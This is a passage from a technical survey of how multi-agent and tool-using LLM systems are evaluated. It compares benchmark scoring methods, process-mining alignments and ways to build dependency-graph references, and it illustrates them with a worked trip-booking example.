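Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *FinMCP-Bench*, use the strictest score. Their benchmark has 613 samples built from real and synthetic requests to a financial assistant. If the reference has the groups $G_1, \dots, G_k$ and the run has the groups $\hat G_1, \dots, \hat G_l$, the run matches when

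$$k = l \quad \text{and} \quad G_i = \hat G_i \text{ for every } i.$$

The order within a group doesn't matter, so `{h1 f1} {f2 h2} {s}` would match the trip's reference. None of the four runs above matches it.

The best of six models matched the reference on only 10.62% of the samples that needed several tools in one turn, although its F1 score for choosing the right tools was 69.42%. This gap is weak evidence of trouble with parallel calls, because only 73 of these 249 samples contain any. Length alone could explain the low match rate. The samples average almost six steps, and a model that got each of six steps right 69% of the time, independently, would get all six right only about 11% of the time.

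*M³-Bench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives partial credit instead. It tests models on tasks that combine images with 232 tools, and its references contain 1,337 calls in 644 steps. It first pairs each call in the run with a similar call in the reference, even if the two are in different steps, and then scores the structure in three ways.

Order consistency looks at pairs of matched calls that are in different steps of the reference and also in different steps of the run:

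$$\text{order consistency} = 1 - \frac{\text{pairs in reversed order}}{\text{all such pairs}}.$$

The early run has eight such pairs and reverses one of them, `f2` and `s`, so it scores 7/8.

Merge purity falls when the agent puts calls from different reference steps into one message. Let $P(b)$ be the share of matched calls in message $b$, and let $q_{a|b}$ be the share of that message's matched calls that come from reference step $a$. (Zhou and colleagues weight both by how similar the matched calls are.) If $k$ reference steps have at least one match, then

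$$\text{merge purity} = 1 - \frac{1}{\log k} \sum_b P(b) \Big( -\sum_a q_{a|b} \log q_{a|b} \Big).$$

The expression in brackets is the entropy of a message, which is zero if all its calls come from one step. In the batched run, the second message contains three of the five calls (two bookings and an itinerary). Its entropy is about 0.64, so merge purity is $1 - 0.6 \times 0.64 / \log 3$, or about 0.65.

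Step coherence covers the opposite case, in which the agent splits a reference step over several messages. A step split over $j$ messages scores $1/j$, and the final score is the average of the step scores, weighted by the number of matched calls in each step. The serial run splits both pairs of calls, so it scores 0.6.

GPT-5 had the best scores of the 14 models, with 0.290 for order consistency, 0.453 for merge purity and 0.502 for step coherence. These scores understate its performance on the calls it matched, because Zhou and colleagues multiply each task's score by its recall so that a model can't do well by making only a few easy calls. Dividing by GPT-5's recall of 0.627 gives averages of about 0.46, 0.72 and 0.80 for the matched calls.

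Even the corrected figures for order seem too low. An agent that made its calls in random order would average 0.5 for order consistency, above the corrected scores of GPT-5 (0.46) and Claude 4.5 Haiku (0.27). The models probably weren't worse than chance. The formula is undefined for a run with no pairs to compare, and the benchmark seems to count such runs as zero. Claude 4.5 Haiku averaged 0.8 steps per task, so many of its runs can't have had any pairs. The published order scores therefore partly measure how much the models left undone.

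Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, present AuditKIT, an evaluation library with separate scores for calls made too late and too early. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the reference steps with at least two calls, and $\mathcal{Q}$ the run's messages with at least two matched calls. Then

$$\text{parallel recall} = \frac{\text{steps in } \mathcal{G} \text{ that the run completes in one message}}{|\mathcal{G}|},$$

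$$\text{parallel precision} = \frac{\text{messages in } \mathcal{Q} \text{ whose matched calls share one reference step}}{|\mathcal{Q}|}.$$

Low recall means the agent made independent calls one by one, and low precision means it batched dependent calls, issuing some before their inputs existed. The batched run has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/2. AuditKIT also considers all possible pairings of calls together, which avoids the mistake with the two double rooms that a verifier can make when it pairs actions one at a time.

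Arora and colleagues tried these scores on two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B. On questions that need several independent calls, parallel recall was between 0.83 and 0.89. Precision was always 1.00, but as they point out, this is uninformative. Each reference had only one step, so the models had no other step to mix in. Precision still needs to be tested on tasks with dependent steps.

This is how the scores rate the four runs. The last row counts the four arrows that remain without the delegation.

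| Score | Serial (valid) | Hotel first (valid) | Early (wrong) | Batched (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Order consistency | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Merge purity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Step coherence | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Parallel recall | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Parallel precision | undefined | undefined | 1 | 1/2 |
| Share of arrows | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/4 |

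Only the share of arrows gives full marks to both valid runs and lower scores to both wrong runs. Order consistency can't distinguish the hotel-first run from the early one. The reference puts both searches in its first step and both bookings in its second, so booking the hotel before searching for flights counts as a reversal, although the task allows it. Sorting actions into steps adds ordering constraints that the task doesn't require whenever the task consists of parallel chains.

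All three evaluations test a single model, and their scores don't apply directly to several agents. F and H never put calls in the same message, so parallel recall would be zero for run 1 even though they worked at the same time. An evaluator could instead apply parallel recall to O's delegations, checking whether O started both subagents in one message.

### Is needless waiting a mistake?

The serial run books the same trip as the reference but gets zero for parallel recall. One argument for marking it down is that the agent failed to notice that the searches were independent, so the customer had to wait longer. If each message takes ten seconds, the serial run takes 50 seconds instead of 30, which could be too long for a task with a deadline. When Zhou and colleagues build their references, a judge model merges operations that could have run concurrently, so an agent that makes those calls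 one by one can't get full marks for step coherence.

The delay should arguably count only as inefficiency, because the result is just as good. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that making independent calls one at a time can be functionally correct, and they say their scores measure adherence to the reference's structure, not success at the task. Waiting can even be safer. The overspending in run 3 wouldn't have happened if one subagent had finished before the other started, yet a score that rewards parallel work would favour that run.

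By default, it is better to report slowness separately than to let it lower the order score. A low order score should mean that something happened too early, and a developer can't tell whether that happened if slowness lowers the score too. One easy measure of slowness is the run's duration divided by the time that its longest chain of dependent calls would take, which is 50/30, or about 1.7, for the serial run. If a deadline matters, the developer can make it an explicit requirement, as Gaia2 does with its time windows.

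### Alignments

Process mining, the study of business processes through their event logs, has a more general method of giving partial credit, called alignment. An alignment is a list of edits that reconciles a run with a model of acceptable behaviour. The model is usually a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places when actions occur. An action can occur only when every place leading into it holds a token, so an action with two such places has to wait for both, as the itinerary does in the trip example. Any dependency graph can be converted into a Petri net, with a place for each arrow.

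The alignment goes through the run and the model together, using three kinds of move:

- In a synchronous move, the run and the model take the same action. This normally costs nothing.
- In a log move, the run contains an action that the model doesn't take at that point. This amounts to deleting the action and normally costs 1.
- In a model move, the model takes an action that the run lacks at that point. This amounts to inserting the action and normally costs 1.

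An optimal alignment $\gamma$ has the lowest total cost:

$$\text{cost} = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{\text{moves } m \text{ in } \gamma} \kappa(m),$$

where $\kappa(m)$ is the cost of a move.

Run 1 costs nothing because the model allows its order. Run 2 costs 2, since `f2` has to move from the end to a place before `s`:

| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 2 | d | f1 | h1 | h2 | – | s | f2 |
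| Model | d | f1 | h1 | h2 | f2 | s | – |

A single edit can't repair run 2, because it would leave five or seven actions and every valid run has six. Moving `s` to the end would also take two edits, so the software may report either repair.

If the model were one fixed sequence, the cost would be $m + n - 2L$, where $m$ and $n$ are the lengths of the two sequences and $L$ is the length of their LCS. Run 1 would then have a cost of 4. If the model is a graph, the run can be aligned with the closest valid order, so harmless reordering adds no cost.

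The penalties can also vary by action, so a developer might set a small penalty for an extra search and a large one for an extra payment. But an alignment compares only actions and their order, so run 3 receives no penalty despite the overspending. In run 4, where the hotel loses the room, a correct second search and booking add a penalty of 2 unless the model allows for them.

An ordinary alignment treats a log as a sequence, so it can make independent events look dependent. A partial-order alignment takes a partially ordered run as input and produces a partially ordered result. *Computing Alignments for Partially-ordered Traces Through Petri Net Unfoldings* (Siddiqui, van der Aalst and Schuster, 2025) also compares the dependencies in the run with those in the model and lists any that appear in only one. The paper's software separates runs that fit the model from runs that contain the right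 actions but deviate from its order.

For run 2, the alignment cost depends on where the partial order comes from. Siddiqui and colleagues use timestamps, so one event precedes another if it ended before the other started. This puts `s` before `f2`, and the alignment costs 2. With vector clocks, the two events are concurrent, because O acted without F's report. The alignment can then put `f2` first without adding to the cost, and the mistake appears only in the list of dependencies, where `f2` → `s` is in the model but not in the run. The same happens if F books just in time by luck. An evaluator who uses vector clocks therefore needs to read this list as well as the cost.

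### How long alignments take

The standard algorithm searches the combined states of the run and the model for the path with the lowest total penalty. It usually uses A*, which guides the search with an estimate of the remaining penalty. If $k$ agents each take $n$ steps, their progress alone has $(n+1)^k$ possible states. With four steps each, five agents have 3,125 possible states, and 20 agents, the number that Claude Code can run at once, have about 95 trillion. A* usually visits only a small fraction of these.

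Unfolding a Petri net avoids some of this growth. The algorithm adds one event at a time, together with the events it depends on, so it tracks F's and H's progress separately until an action needs both. It extends the partial result with the lowest penalty first and stops when it reaches the end of the process.

Unfolding seems to be faster only for highly concurrent processes. Siddiqui and colleagues generated processes with different amounts of parallelism and compared unfolding with an older method for partial orders. Unfolding with a cost estimate was the fastest method at 70% parallelism, but at 30% the methods were about equally fast. On a real log of 13,087 loan applications, the older method was faster for runs with few deviations.

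*FoldA* (Geurtjens and Lu, 2025) compared unfolding with ordinary A* alignment on 19 pairs of logs and models, including logs from healthcare and banking. A* took 71–99% less time than unfolding, although it usually had more states waiting in its queue. Unfolding averaged less than a second per run on ten of the 13 real-life pairs, but on another, about 30% of runs hit the 100-second limit. In separate tests on 485 synthetic models, choices between alternative branches slowed unfolding down more than concurrency did, which could be a problem for references that allow several strategies. All the runs were sequential, so the study doesn't show how unfolding performs on runs recorded as partial orders. For an evaluator with few agents, ordinary A* is probably the better choice.

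*Computational Complexity of Alignments* (Schwanen, Pakusa and van der Aalst, 2026) shows that computing alignments is NP-complete even for models without loops or choices, the kind a dependency graph produces, so no method is likely to be fast in every case. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether a log could be an interleaving of several given sequences, which is familiar from multi-agent logs. If ten agents all call tools named `search` and `book`, and the log doesn't record which agent made each call, the program has to work out which calls belong to which agent, and the number of combinations grows very quickly.

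The problem is much easier when every action has its own label. Alignments then take polynomial time for process trees, which are models built from sequences, parallel branches, choices and loops. The trip is a process tree, since F's chain and H's chain run in parallel between `d` and `s`. Labelling each call with its agent as well as its tool therefore makes alignments faster to compute, provided no agent repeats a call. Alignments also take polynomial time if there is a fixed limit on the number of tokens the model can hold at once, which is roughly the number of branches in progress.

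### From business logs to agents

Siddiqui and colleagues, like Geurtjens and Lu, tested their methods only on business, benchmark and synthetic logs, not on language-model agents. The closest work on language models is more limited. *AgentLTL* adapts conformance checking, the wider practice of comparing logs with process models, to tool-using agents, but it uses ordering rules instead of alignments. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) sorts the steps of a model's mathematical reasoning into 20 types, such as "Justify Step", and uses alignments to compare them with a reference. It covers only one model reasoning alone, so it doesn't test concurrency.

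Business logs for an insurance or loan process use a short list of named activities, while an agent can search for the same hotel in dozens of ways. An evaluator therefore has to decide which calls are equivalent before computing an alignment. Failing to match two equivalent calls adds a penalty of 2, one for deleting the agent's call and one for inserting the expected one. Run 2, which sent the itinerary too early, has the same penalty, so a correctly timed booking with an unfamiliar room name could score just as badly.

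## Building references and allowing several strategies

Graph comparison and alignment both need a reference to start from. Annotators drew Gaia2's graphs by hand, which is slow and has to be repeated when the tools or policies change. A program can instead build references from a written procedure or from recordings of earlier runs, but a procedure covers only the routes its writers thought of, and recordings mix what the task requires with what the agents happened to do.

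### Compiling a written procedure

PyPI's *Traxgen* page documents a Python package that turns a procedure and a set of customer records into reference trajectories. The developer describes the procedure in three parts:

- The steps are all the tool calls the agent might make, in order, with the source of each argument.
- The "soft ordering" lists groups of calls that can occur in any order.
- The conditionals are rules that skip a step, end the procedure early or change a call's arguments, depending on the customer's data or an earlier result.

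Traxgen applies the conditionals to each customer, fills in the arguments and generates the permitted sequences of calls. In the documentation's longest example, an agent suspends an employee's account. The agent asks for the type of suspension and the reason, in either order, and then checks the account's status. If the account is already suspended, the procedure ends after four calls. Otherwise it takes six calls, or seven for a temporary suspension, because the agent also has to ask for a reactivation date. The evaluator gets the right reference for each employee without writing all three by hand.

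Soft ordering doesn't exactly match the trip's valid orders. If the developer puts the two searches in one group and the two bookings in the next, Traxgen permits four of the six valid orders. It leaves out the two in which one subagent finishes before the other starts, including the naive reference. Putting all four actions in a single group permits 24 orders, and in 18 of these at least one subagent books before it searches. Two parallel chains need a separate dependency from each search to its own booking, so for concurrent agents it would be better to compile the procedure into a dependency graph and check runs against that.

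The workshop paper *Traxgen* reports that the package's trajectories align with human-validated references and are more accurate than those of every LLM configuration tested, with median speedups averaging over 17,000 times. This speed lets a developer regenerate all the references whenever the procedure changes. The agreement with human-validated references mainly shows that the program follows a procedure correctly. If the procedure omits a good route, Traxgen will omit it too.

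*World of Workflows* (2026), a benchmark for agents in business software, instead builds trajectories from a graph of tools, with an arrow wherever one tool's output can serve as another's input. A program picks a tool at random, works backwards through that tool's required inputs, and repeats this until the trajectory is long enough. Nobody has to run the tools by hand to record a trajectory, but the arrows cover only data dependencies, so they miss any order that only a policy requires.

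*AgentEval* supports graphs taken from a workflow's specification and graphs inferred from actual runs, and compares them to detect missing steps and unexpected branches. About 12% of its traces didn't form an acyclic graph, so the software had to unroll loops or use timestamps to separate branches.

### Inferring a partial order from recorded runs

If nobody has written the procedure down, a program can try to recover it from successful runs. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) treats each recorded sequence as a possibly noisy linear extension of a hidden partial order. Its method, BPOP, looks for the partial orders that best explain all the sequences together.

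BPOP gives each action $a$ a list of $K$ numbers, $U_{a,1}, \dots, U_{a,K}$. Action $a$ must come before action $b$ exactly when

$$U_{a,k} > U_{b,k} \quad \text{for every } k = 1, \dots, K.$$

Each position in the list ranks all the actions, and one action must precede another only if all $K$ rankings place it earlier. The trip needs two rankings to determine its partial order. BPOP estimates $K$ from the data and favors small values.

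The method also needs a model of how an agent chooses its next action. Let $R$ be the actions that remain and $F$ the ones among them that are ready, meaning that everything they require has already happened. Let $S(a)$ be the number of remaining actions that depend on $a$. If $a$ is ready, the probability that the agent chooses it is

$$p(a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{(1+S(a))^{\beta}}{\sum_{b \in F} (1+S(b))^{\beta}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{|R|}.$$

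If $a$ isn't ready, only the last term remains. Under this formula, the agent tends to choose actions that unlock more work, and $\beta$ controls how strongly. The small constant $\varepsilon$ allows for mistakes and logging errors. Li and colleagues don't claim that agents really count the actions they unlock, but the formula is quick to compute and avoids counting linear extensions. An older Bayesian method that does count linear extensions would have needed over 1,000 hours on a workflow of 22 tasks, while BPOP took about two hours.

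For run 1, suppose $\beta = 1$ and ignore $\varepsilon$. After the delegation, each search has probability 1/2 because two later actions depend on each. Once H has searched, F's search has weight 3 and H's booking has weight 2, so F's search has probability 3/5. The two bookings are then equally likely, so run 1 has probability $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac35 \cdot \tfrac12 = 0.15$. In run 2, the itinerary action occurs before it is ready, so with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ run 2 is about 200 times less likely than run 1.

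BPOP samples many partial orders, favouring those that fit the runs well, and estimates the probability of each arrow from the samples. By default, it keeps an arrow if this probability is at least 1/3, since any two actions have three possible relations ($a$ first, $b$ first or no required order).

Li and colleagues tested the method on six cloud-computing tasks, for which cloud architects had specified the correct graphs, and on two scientific workflows with known graphs. These are the F1 scores for recovering the correct arrows, next to those of Heuristics Miner, an established process-mining method:

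| Data | Actions per task | BPOP | Heuristics Miner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud tasks | 5–12 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| SRASearch workflow | 22 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Epigenomics workflow | 41 | 0.79 | 0.38 |

BPOP is clearly better, but its graphs would be risky to use as references without review. On the cloud tasks, the graphs accepted only 85% of the successful runs in the data, so an evaluator using these graphs would have failed about one in seven of them.

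This is partly deliberate, because Li and colleagues use the graphs to execute tasks, where a missing arrow can let an action start before its inputs exist, while an extra arrow only slows execution. On Epigenomics, BPOP added 20 false arrows and missed only four true ones. In evaluation, however, a false arrow causes a valid order to be marked as a failure.

### Requirement or habit?

If F books the flight before H searches for a hotel in every recorded run, H may need the arrival time, or the orchestrator may just always start with flights. More recordings from the same orchestrator won't show which explanation is right, because the logs would look the same either way.

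If ten runs all followed the order of the naive reference, BPOP would strongly favour treating that order as a requirement. With $\beta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a strict chain makes these runs about nine million times more probable than the trip's true graph does, because the true graph allows other orders that never appeared. If one of the ten runs were run 1 instead, the chain would still make the runs about 80 times more probable, since the model can treat one exception as noise.

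What matters is therefore how often the runs show independent actions in both orders. Li and colleagues measure this as the share of truly unordered pairs that appear both ways round. On the cloud tasks, the F1 score rose from 0.57 when this share was 60% to 0.95 when it was 90%. (Another table in the paper gives lower scores, 0.33 and 0.87, but shows the same jump.)

Runs from real agents varied much less. The 54 runs that Li and colleagues collected from several models covered every unordered pair on the simplest task, but only 12.5% to 53% on the other five. To reach the higher levels of coverage, the researchers sampled extra sequences from the correct graphs. The good scores are therefore evidence that BPOP can recover a partial order from varied runs, but weak evidence of how it would do on runs that a developer could collect without knowing the correct graph.

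Li and colleagues recommend collecting runs from several different models, with settings that make their output more random, and stopping when new runs no longer reveal pairs that occur in both orders. Different models seem likely to have different habits, but they may also share some. With concurrent agents, the environment can also create an apparent habit. If the hotel website is always slower than the airline's, the hotel booking may come last in every run, whichever model is used.

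An evaluator who controls the tools can test this directly by adding random delays to F's and H's calls. If the trip still works out when the hotel is booked first, the order isn't required. But the final state isn't enough to judge whether the trip worked out, because delays will also produce runs like run 2, where O sends the itinerary too early and the final state is normally fine. If such runs count as successes, the program will learn that the itinerary doesn't have to wait for the flight. This could easily happen in practice, because Cao and colleagues found violations in at least 27% of the runs that τ-bench had counted as successes.

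### Tracing values through the arguments

Logs contain the arguments of calls as well as their order, and *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) traces where each argument came from. It draws an arrow from call $a$ to call $b$ only if $b$ uses a value that must have come from $a$, which requires ruling out the user's request, default values and every other earlier call. If another source remains plausible, it marks the dependency as "suspected" and doesn't enforce any order.

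This rule works well for the trip, even with a single recording. The flight booking uses an identifier from the flight search, and the itinerary contains both booking numbers, so those arrows are secure. The hotel search uses nothing from the flight booking, so no arrow connects them, however often they occur in that order. The arrows from the delegation to the searches might only be suspected, because the dates also appear in the customer's request.

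El Yadouni and Li tested an automated version of the rule on 3,350 artificial travel dialogues with 15,775 known dependencies. Assuming each call depends on the previous one gave a precision of 0.584, so over 40% of the arrows were wrong. The argument rule had a precision of 0.928 and a recall of 0.943.

The program still relied heavily on the order of calls, however, because it chose the most recent one when several earlier calls could have produced a value. Choosing among them at random reduced precision to 0.403, and accepting only cases with a single candidate gave perfect precision but a recall of 0.071. Recency is probably a worse guide when agents act concurrently, because the most recent call in the log may belong to another agent. The test also hid the tools' outputs and many of the values. Complete outputs would make the right source easier to identify, which is another reason to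 store them.

The argument rule also misses policy requirements, such as the refund agent's eligibility check. A sensible way to build a graph is to take the data dependencies from arguments, add the policy's ordering rules by hand, and use random delays to test any pair that is still unclear.

### One graph, one strategy

A dependency graph permits every valid order of a fixed set of actions, but the customer might be just as happy with a train, or with a package deal that covers transport and the room in one booking. A package deal involves neither `f2` nor `h2`, so it would fail the trip's graph however good it was. If the graph records which agent acts, it also favours a particular division of labour, even though O could do all the work without subagents. *DynSTEER* similarly objects that evaluators using a single reference path mark down legitimate exploration.

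El Yadouni and Li point out in their work on TraceCompiler that a trace records the path an agent took but can't show which other paths would have worked. In three recorded runs of a payment task, the agent found the recipient twice through the payment app's friend list and once through the phone's contacts. They first concluded that the workflow needed both routes. They withdrew the claim after executing the workflow with one route at a time, because the phone's contacts alone were enough for all three tasks.

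The obvious way to allow several strategies is to keep several references and accept a run that matches any of them. *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluator for coding agents, merges two or more successful runs of a task into a prefix tree, in which runs share a path until they diverge. CORE, an earlier evaluator, uses a state machine built from paths that people have checked.

Both methods list sequences, which makes them better suited to single agents. A plain prefix tree built from the naive reference and run 1 would branch after `d` and accept those two orders but reject the other four valid ones. A set of dependency graphs is far more compact, because each graph covers every interleaving of one strategy. The trip might need one graph for separate bookings by plane, one for trains and one for package deals. The evaluator should match the whole team to a single strategy, as with the references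 in Collab-Overcooked, or it may accept a run that combines half of one plan with half of another.

### ForestBench

*ForestBench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to multi-agent systems on a large scale, with 844 queries from seven public datasets and ten successful reference runs per query. More than half of the queries are reasoning questions, and only 4.6% mainly involve tool use. An LLM selected queries that seemed to need several steps, varied skills and separable subtasks, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the queries need several agents.

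The benchmark converts each run into a collaboration graph. Every message, tool call or decision becomes a node, and an arrow shows that one action received information from another. Each node has a role from a shared vocabulary, so systems that name their agents differently are still comparable. The graph leaves out exact timing, so runs that differ only in how independent actions interleave, such as Run 1 and the naive reference, would produce the same graph.

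To build the references, Chen and colleagues ran six multi-agent systems, ranging from debates between agents to fixed pipelines of roles, plus a single agent for comparison. They gave the systems the correct answer as a target and kept only the runs that reached it. The ten references for each query form its "forest".

#### The similarity formula

The similarity of a run's graph $G$ and a reference graph $G'$ is

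$$\text{sim}(G, G') = 0.4\, s_{\text{node}} + 0.4\, s_{\text{edge}} + 0.2\, s_{\text{topo}}.$$

If $R$ is the list of roles in a graph, with repeats, and $B$ is the set of role pairs that its arrows connect, then

$$s_{\text{node}} = \frac{|R \cap R'|}{|R \cup R'|}, \qquad s_{\text{edge}} = \frac{|B \cap B'|}{|B \cup B'|}.$$

The last term compares the sizes of the graphs. Let $\rho_{\text{nodes}}$ be the smaller of the two node counts divided by the larger, and let $\rho_{\text{arrows}}$ be the same ratio for arrows. Then

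$$s_{\text{topo}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{nodes}} + \rho_{\text{arrows}}}{2}.$$

Forest Match is the weighted mean of a run's similarity to all the references, and Best Similarity is its similarity to the closest one:

$$\text{Forest Match} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, \text{sim}(G, G_k)}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad \text{Best Similarity} = \max_k\, \text{sim}(G, G_k).$$

The weights $w_k$ are larger for references that are simpler and use less text.

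The formula is very coarse, as the trip shows. Suppose that O is the orchestrator, F and H are both workers, and the reference is the usual division of labour. Run 1 has a similarity of 1, and so does run 3, in which F and H overspend. In run 2, O sends the itinerary without F's report, so one of the six arrows is missing. The similarity is still 0.98, because H's report also connects a worker to the orchestrator and the set of role pairs doesn't change. If O correctly does all the searching and booking itself, the similarity is only 0.24.

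Adding a reference in which O works alone correctly raises that run's Best Similarity to 1, but its Forest Match can stay low. If nine references use subagents, the tenth has O working alone, and all have equal weight, a run identical to the tenth gets a Forest Match of 0.32, while a typical run with subagents gets 0.92. Because Forest Match is a mean, it scores runs higher for using a popular strategy, although a reference set is supposed to make any valid strategy acceptable. Best Similarity, which takes the maximum, is better for judging a single run.

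#### What Forest Match measures

Chen and colleagues ran each of the six systems three times on every query, about 15,000 runs in total. When scoring a system, they excluded the references that system had produced.

| System | Accuracy | Forest Match | Best Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.569 | 0.316 | 0.284 |
| AutoGen | 0.551 | 0.406 | 0.579 |
| MAS-GPT | 0.546 | 0.421 | 0.775 |
| AFlow | 0.538 | 0.347 | 0.507 |
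| MetaGPT | 0.533 | 0.395 | 0.559 |
| Swarm | 0.531 | 0.350 | 0.462 |

Debate has the highest accuracy and the lowest Forest Match. Across all six systems, the rank correlation between accuracy and Forest Match is −0.09, but it rises to 0.6 if Debate is left out. This evidence is weak because there are only six systems and their accuracies are within four percentage points of each other. Still, it gives no reason to use Forest Match in place of a measure of success.

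The table also appears to contain an error. Debate's Best Similarity is lower than its Forest Match, but a maximum can't be lower than a weighted mean of the same numbers. The two columns may use different sets of references. Until someone explains the discrepancy, Debate's exact scores are somewhat uncertain.

The link with accuracy may be weak partly because the choice of collaboration structure hardly mattered on these tasks. On a sample of 60 queries, using a multi-agent system instead of a single agent lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2 to 6.9 percentage points, depending on the underlying model. A measure of structure might predict accuracy better on tasks such as the trip, where agents depend on each other's actions.

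Chen and colleagues anticipate this kind of criticism. They say that the forest doesn't contain every valid way to solve a query, that Forest Match measures alignment with the references and not the quality of the collaboration, and that accuracy has to be reported separately. This is a fair description of the score, which is useful for comparing how systems organise their work. These limits also make Forest Match unsuitable as a pass mark or a training reward, since either use would push agents towards the common structures whether or not these work better.

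#### Stability and damage

The ranking of the six systems was stable in most tests:

- It didn't change when Chen and colleagues rebuilt the references with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5 in place of DeepSeek-V4-Flash.
- It didn't change in any of 36 variations of the rules for selecting queries.
- Removing all the references from one source at a time gave rank correlations (Kendall's τ) of 0.60 to 1.00 with the original ranking.
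- Building references without revealing the answer, on 30 queries, gave a correlation of 0.87.

The test with different models is less demanding than it looks, because the same systems generated the references each time and the researchers found that a system's runs had much the same structure whichever model it used. Results varied more between datasets. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, Debate had the highest Forest Match of the six systems, because successful runs on these tasks more often involve reviewing and revising.

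A stable score can still measure the wrong thing, so the researchers also tested Forest Match on deliberately damaged graphs. Deleting nodes, redirecting arrows, swapping roles and inserting distracting nodes all lowered the score, as expected. But the largest drop, from deleting half the nodes, was only 0.058, while the gap between MAS-GPT and Debate is 0.105. A run that lost half its actions could therefore outscore a complete run by a system with an unusual structure. An evaluator looking for a missing approval or an early itinerary needs a much more sensitive test.

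The comparison scored 1,000 runs in 0.7 seconds, against about 34 minutes for an LLM judge. Building the references took 20.5 million tokens, or about 24,300 per query, but only has to happen once.

### Strategies missing from the set

ForestBench also provides a rough test of how a strategy scores when the references don't include it. Chen and colleagues left out each system's own references, so they compared Debate only with runs by systems that work differently. Debate solved slightly more queries than any of them but still had the lowest match. A new agent with a good new strategy could also match poorly.

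Collecting more successful runs helps only if they include the missing strategy. A method due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next successful run will use a strategy not yet in the set. The developer groups the successful runs by strategy, then divides the number of strategies that occur only once by the total number of runs. If three strategies occur once each in 20 runs, the chance is about 15%. The estimate assumes that future runs will resemble past ones, so it becomes unreliable when the developer switches to a new model, which is also when new strategies are most likely to appear.

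An agent may find a better strategy than the listed ones, which can leave a score undefined. According to *DetourBench* (2026), CORE's efficiency measure compares a run with the longest acceptable path that is no longer than the run itself, so it is undefined when an agent finds a shorter route than any on the list. *DetourBench* instead compares a run with the smallest number of legal actions that could complete the task. This works for every successful run, whatever its strategy, and can distinguish between agents that all succeed. Five models solved eight of the benchmark's 25 tasks on every attempt, but took different numbers of actions. However, the minimum is hard to calculate outside a controlled environment, and the comparison measures only efficiency.

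The practical approach for most developers is to treat a failed match as a reason to look at the run. If the result is good and the run broke no rule, the developer can add its strategy to the set. Checking every mismatch by hand takes a lot of work at first, but less as the set grows. A run should fail automatically only if it breaks a rule that every acceptable strategy must follow. For example, booking a plane, a train or a package deal takes different actions, but in each case O must have confirmation of every booking before it sends the itinerary.

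## Required states and rules over time

A set of rules that every acceptable strategy must follow can serve as the reference on its own. The evaluator specifies what must happen, what must never happen and what must wait until something else has happened, and the agents choose how to do the task within those rules.

### Milestones and minefields

This kind of reference for tool-using agents goes back to *TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis et al., 2024). Apple's benchmark simulates a phone with 34 tools and has 1,032 scenarios in which an agent helps a simulated user. Its milestones are events or states that a good run has to reach, and its minefields are those that a good run has to avoid.

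In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The milestones are:

1. The settings show that cellular service is on.
2. The agent searches the contacts for the right person, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent calls the messaging tool with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains the right phone number and roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

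The agent can check the settings first, or it can try to send the message, get an error and then fix the problem. Extra calls don't matter.

ToolSandbox saves a snapshot of all its databases at every turn. It then looks for the best way to assign the milestones $v_1, \dots, v_m$ to snapshots:

$$\text{score}_{+} = \max_{f} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{sim}\big(v_i,\, s_{f(i)}\big).$$

Here $s_{f(i)}$ is the snapshot assigned to milestone $v_i$, and assignments must respect the order of the milestone graph. The similarity ranges from 0 to 1 and is a geometric mean over the database fields, so a correctly worded text message sent to the wrong number scores 0.

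The same procedure gives a score for the minefields, and the final score is

$$\text{score} = \text{score}_{+} \times [\text{score}_{-} = 0],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. In one scenario, the agent has no way to find out the current time, so any call to the tool that calculates time differences must contain a made-up value. Making that call reduces the whole score to zero. Any similarity above zero is enough, so minefields need exact comparisons. A loose comparison of texts could give a harmless message a zero because it shares a few words with a forbidden one.

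For the trip, the milestones could be a confirmed flight, a confirmed room and then the call that sends the itinerary. Run 1 scores 1. Run 2, in which O sends the itinerary before F has booked the flight, scores 2/3 because no assignment can match all three milestones in the required order. But if the last milestone is instead an itinerary in the customer's inbox, run 2 can also score 1, because the itinerary is still there after F books the flight and the search can match it to a later snapshot. A milestone that describes a lasting state can therefore hide an ordering mistake. Lu and colleagues address this with a "guardrail" that checks whether a database changed between two milestones.

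A minefield can also catch run 3, which every earlier comparison missed. If the minefield is a state in which the bookings cost more than 1,000 euros, run 3 scores 0 regardless of the order in which F and H acted.

ToolSandbox also handles one form of concurrency well. When a model issues dependent calls in parallel, the environment makes the resulting race fail every time. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus scored 69.2 and 74.5 on scenarios with hidden dependencies, while the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet scored 82.6 and 84.5. Lu and colleagues attribute the larger models' lower scores to their tendency to make such calls in parallel. All four models are long out of date, but the technique is still worth copying because most tests might miss the same mistake with ordinary timing.

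The benchmark leaves out tools that finish later and interrupt the agent, such as a timer. Its milestones also took a lot of work to write. One expert wrote them, another tried to complete each task by hand, and at least four rounds of tests with models followed.

### What later work did with milestones

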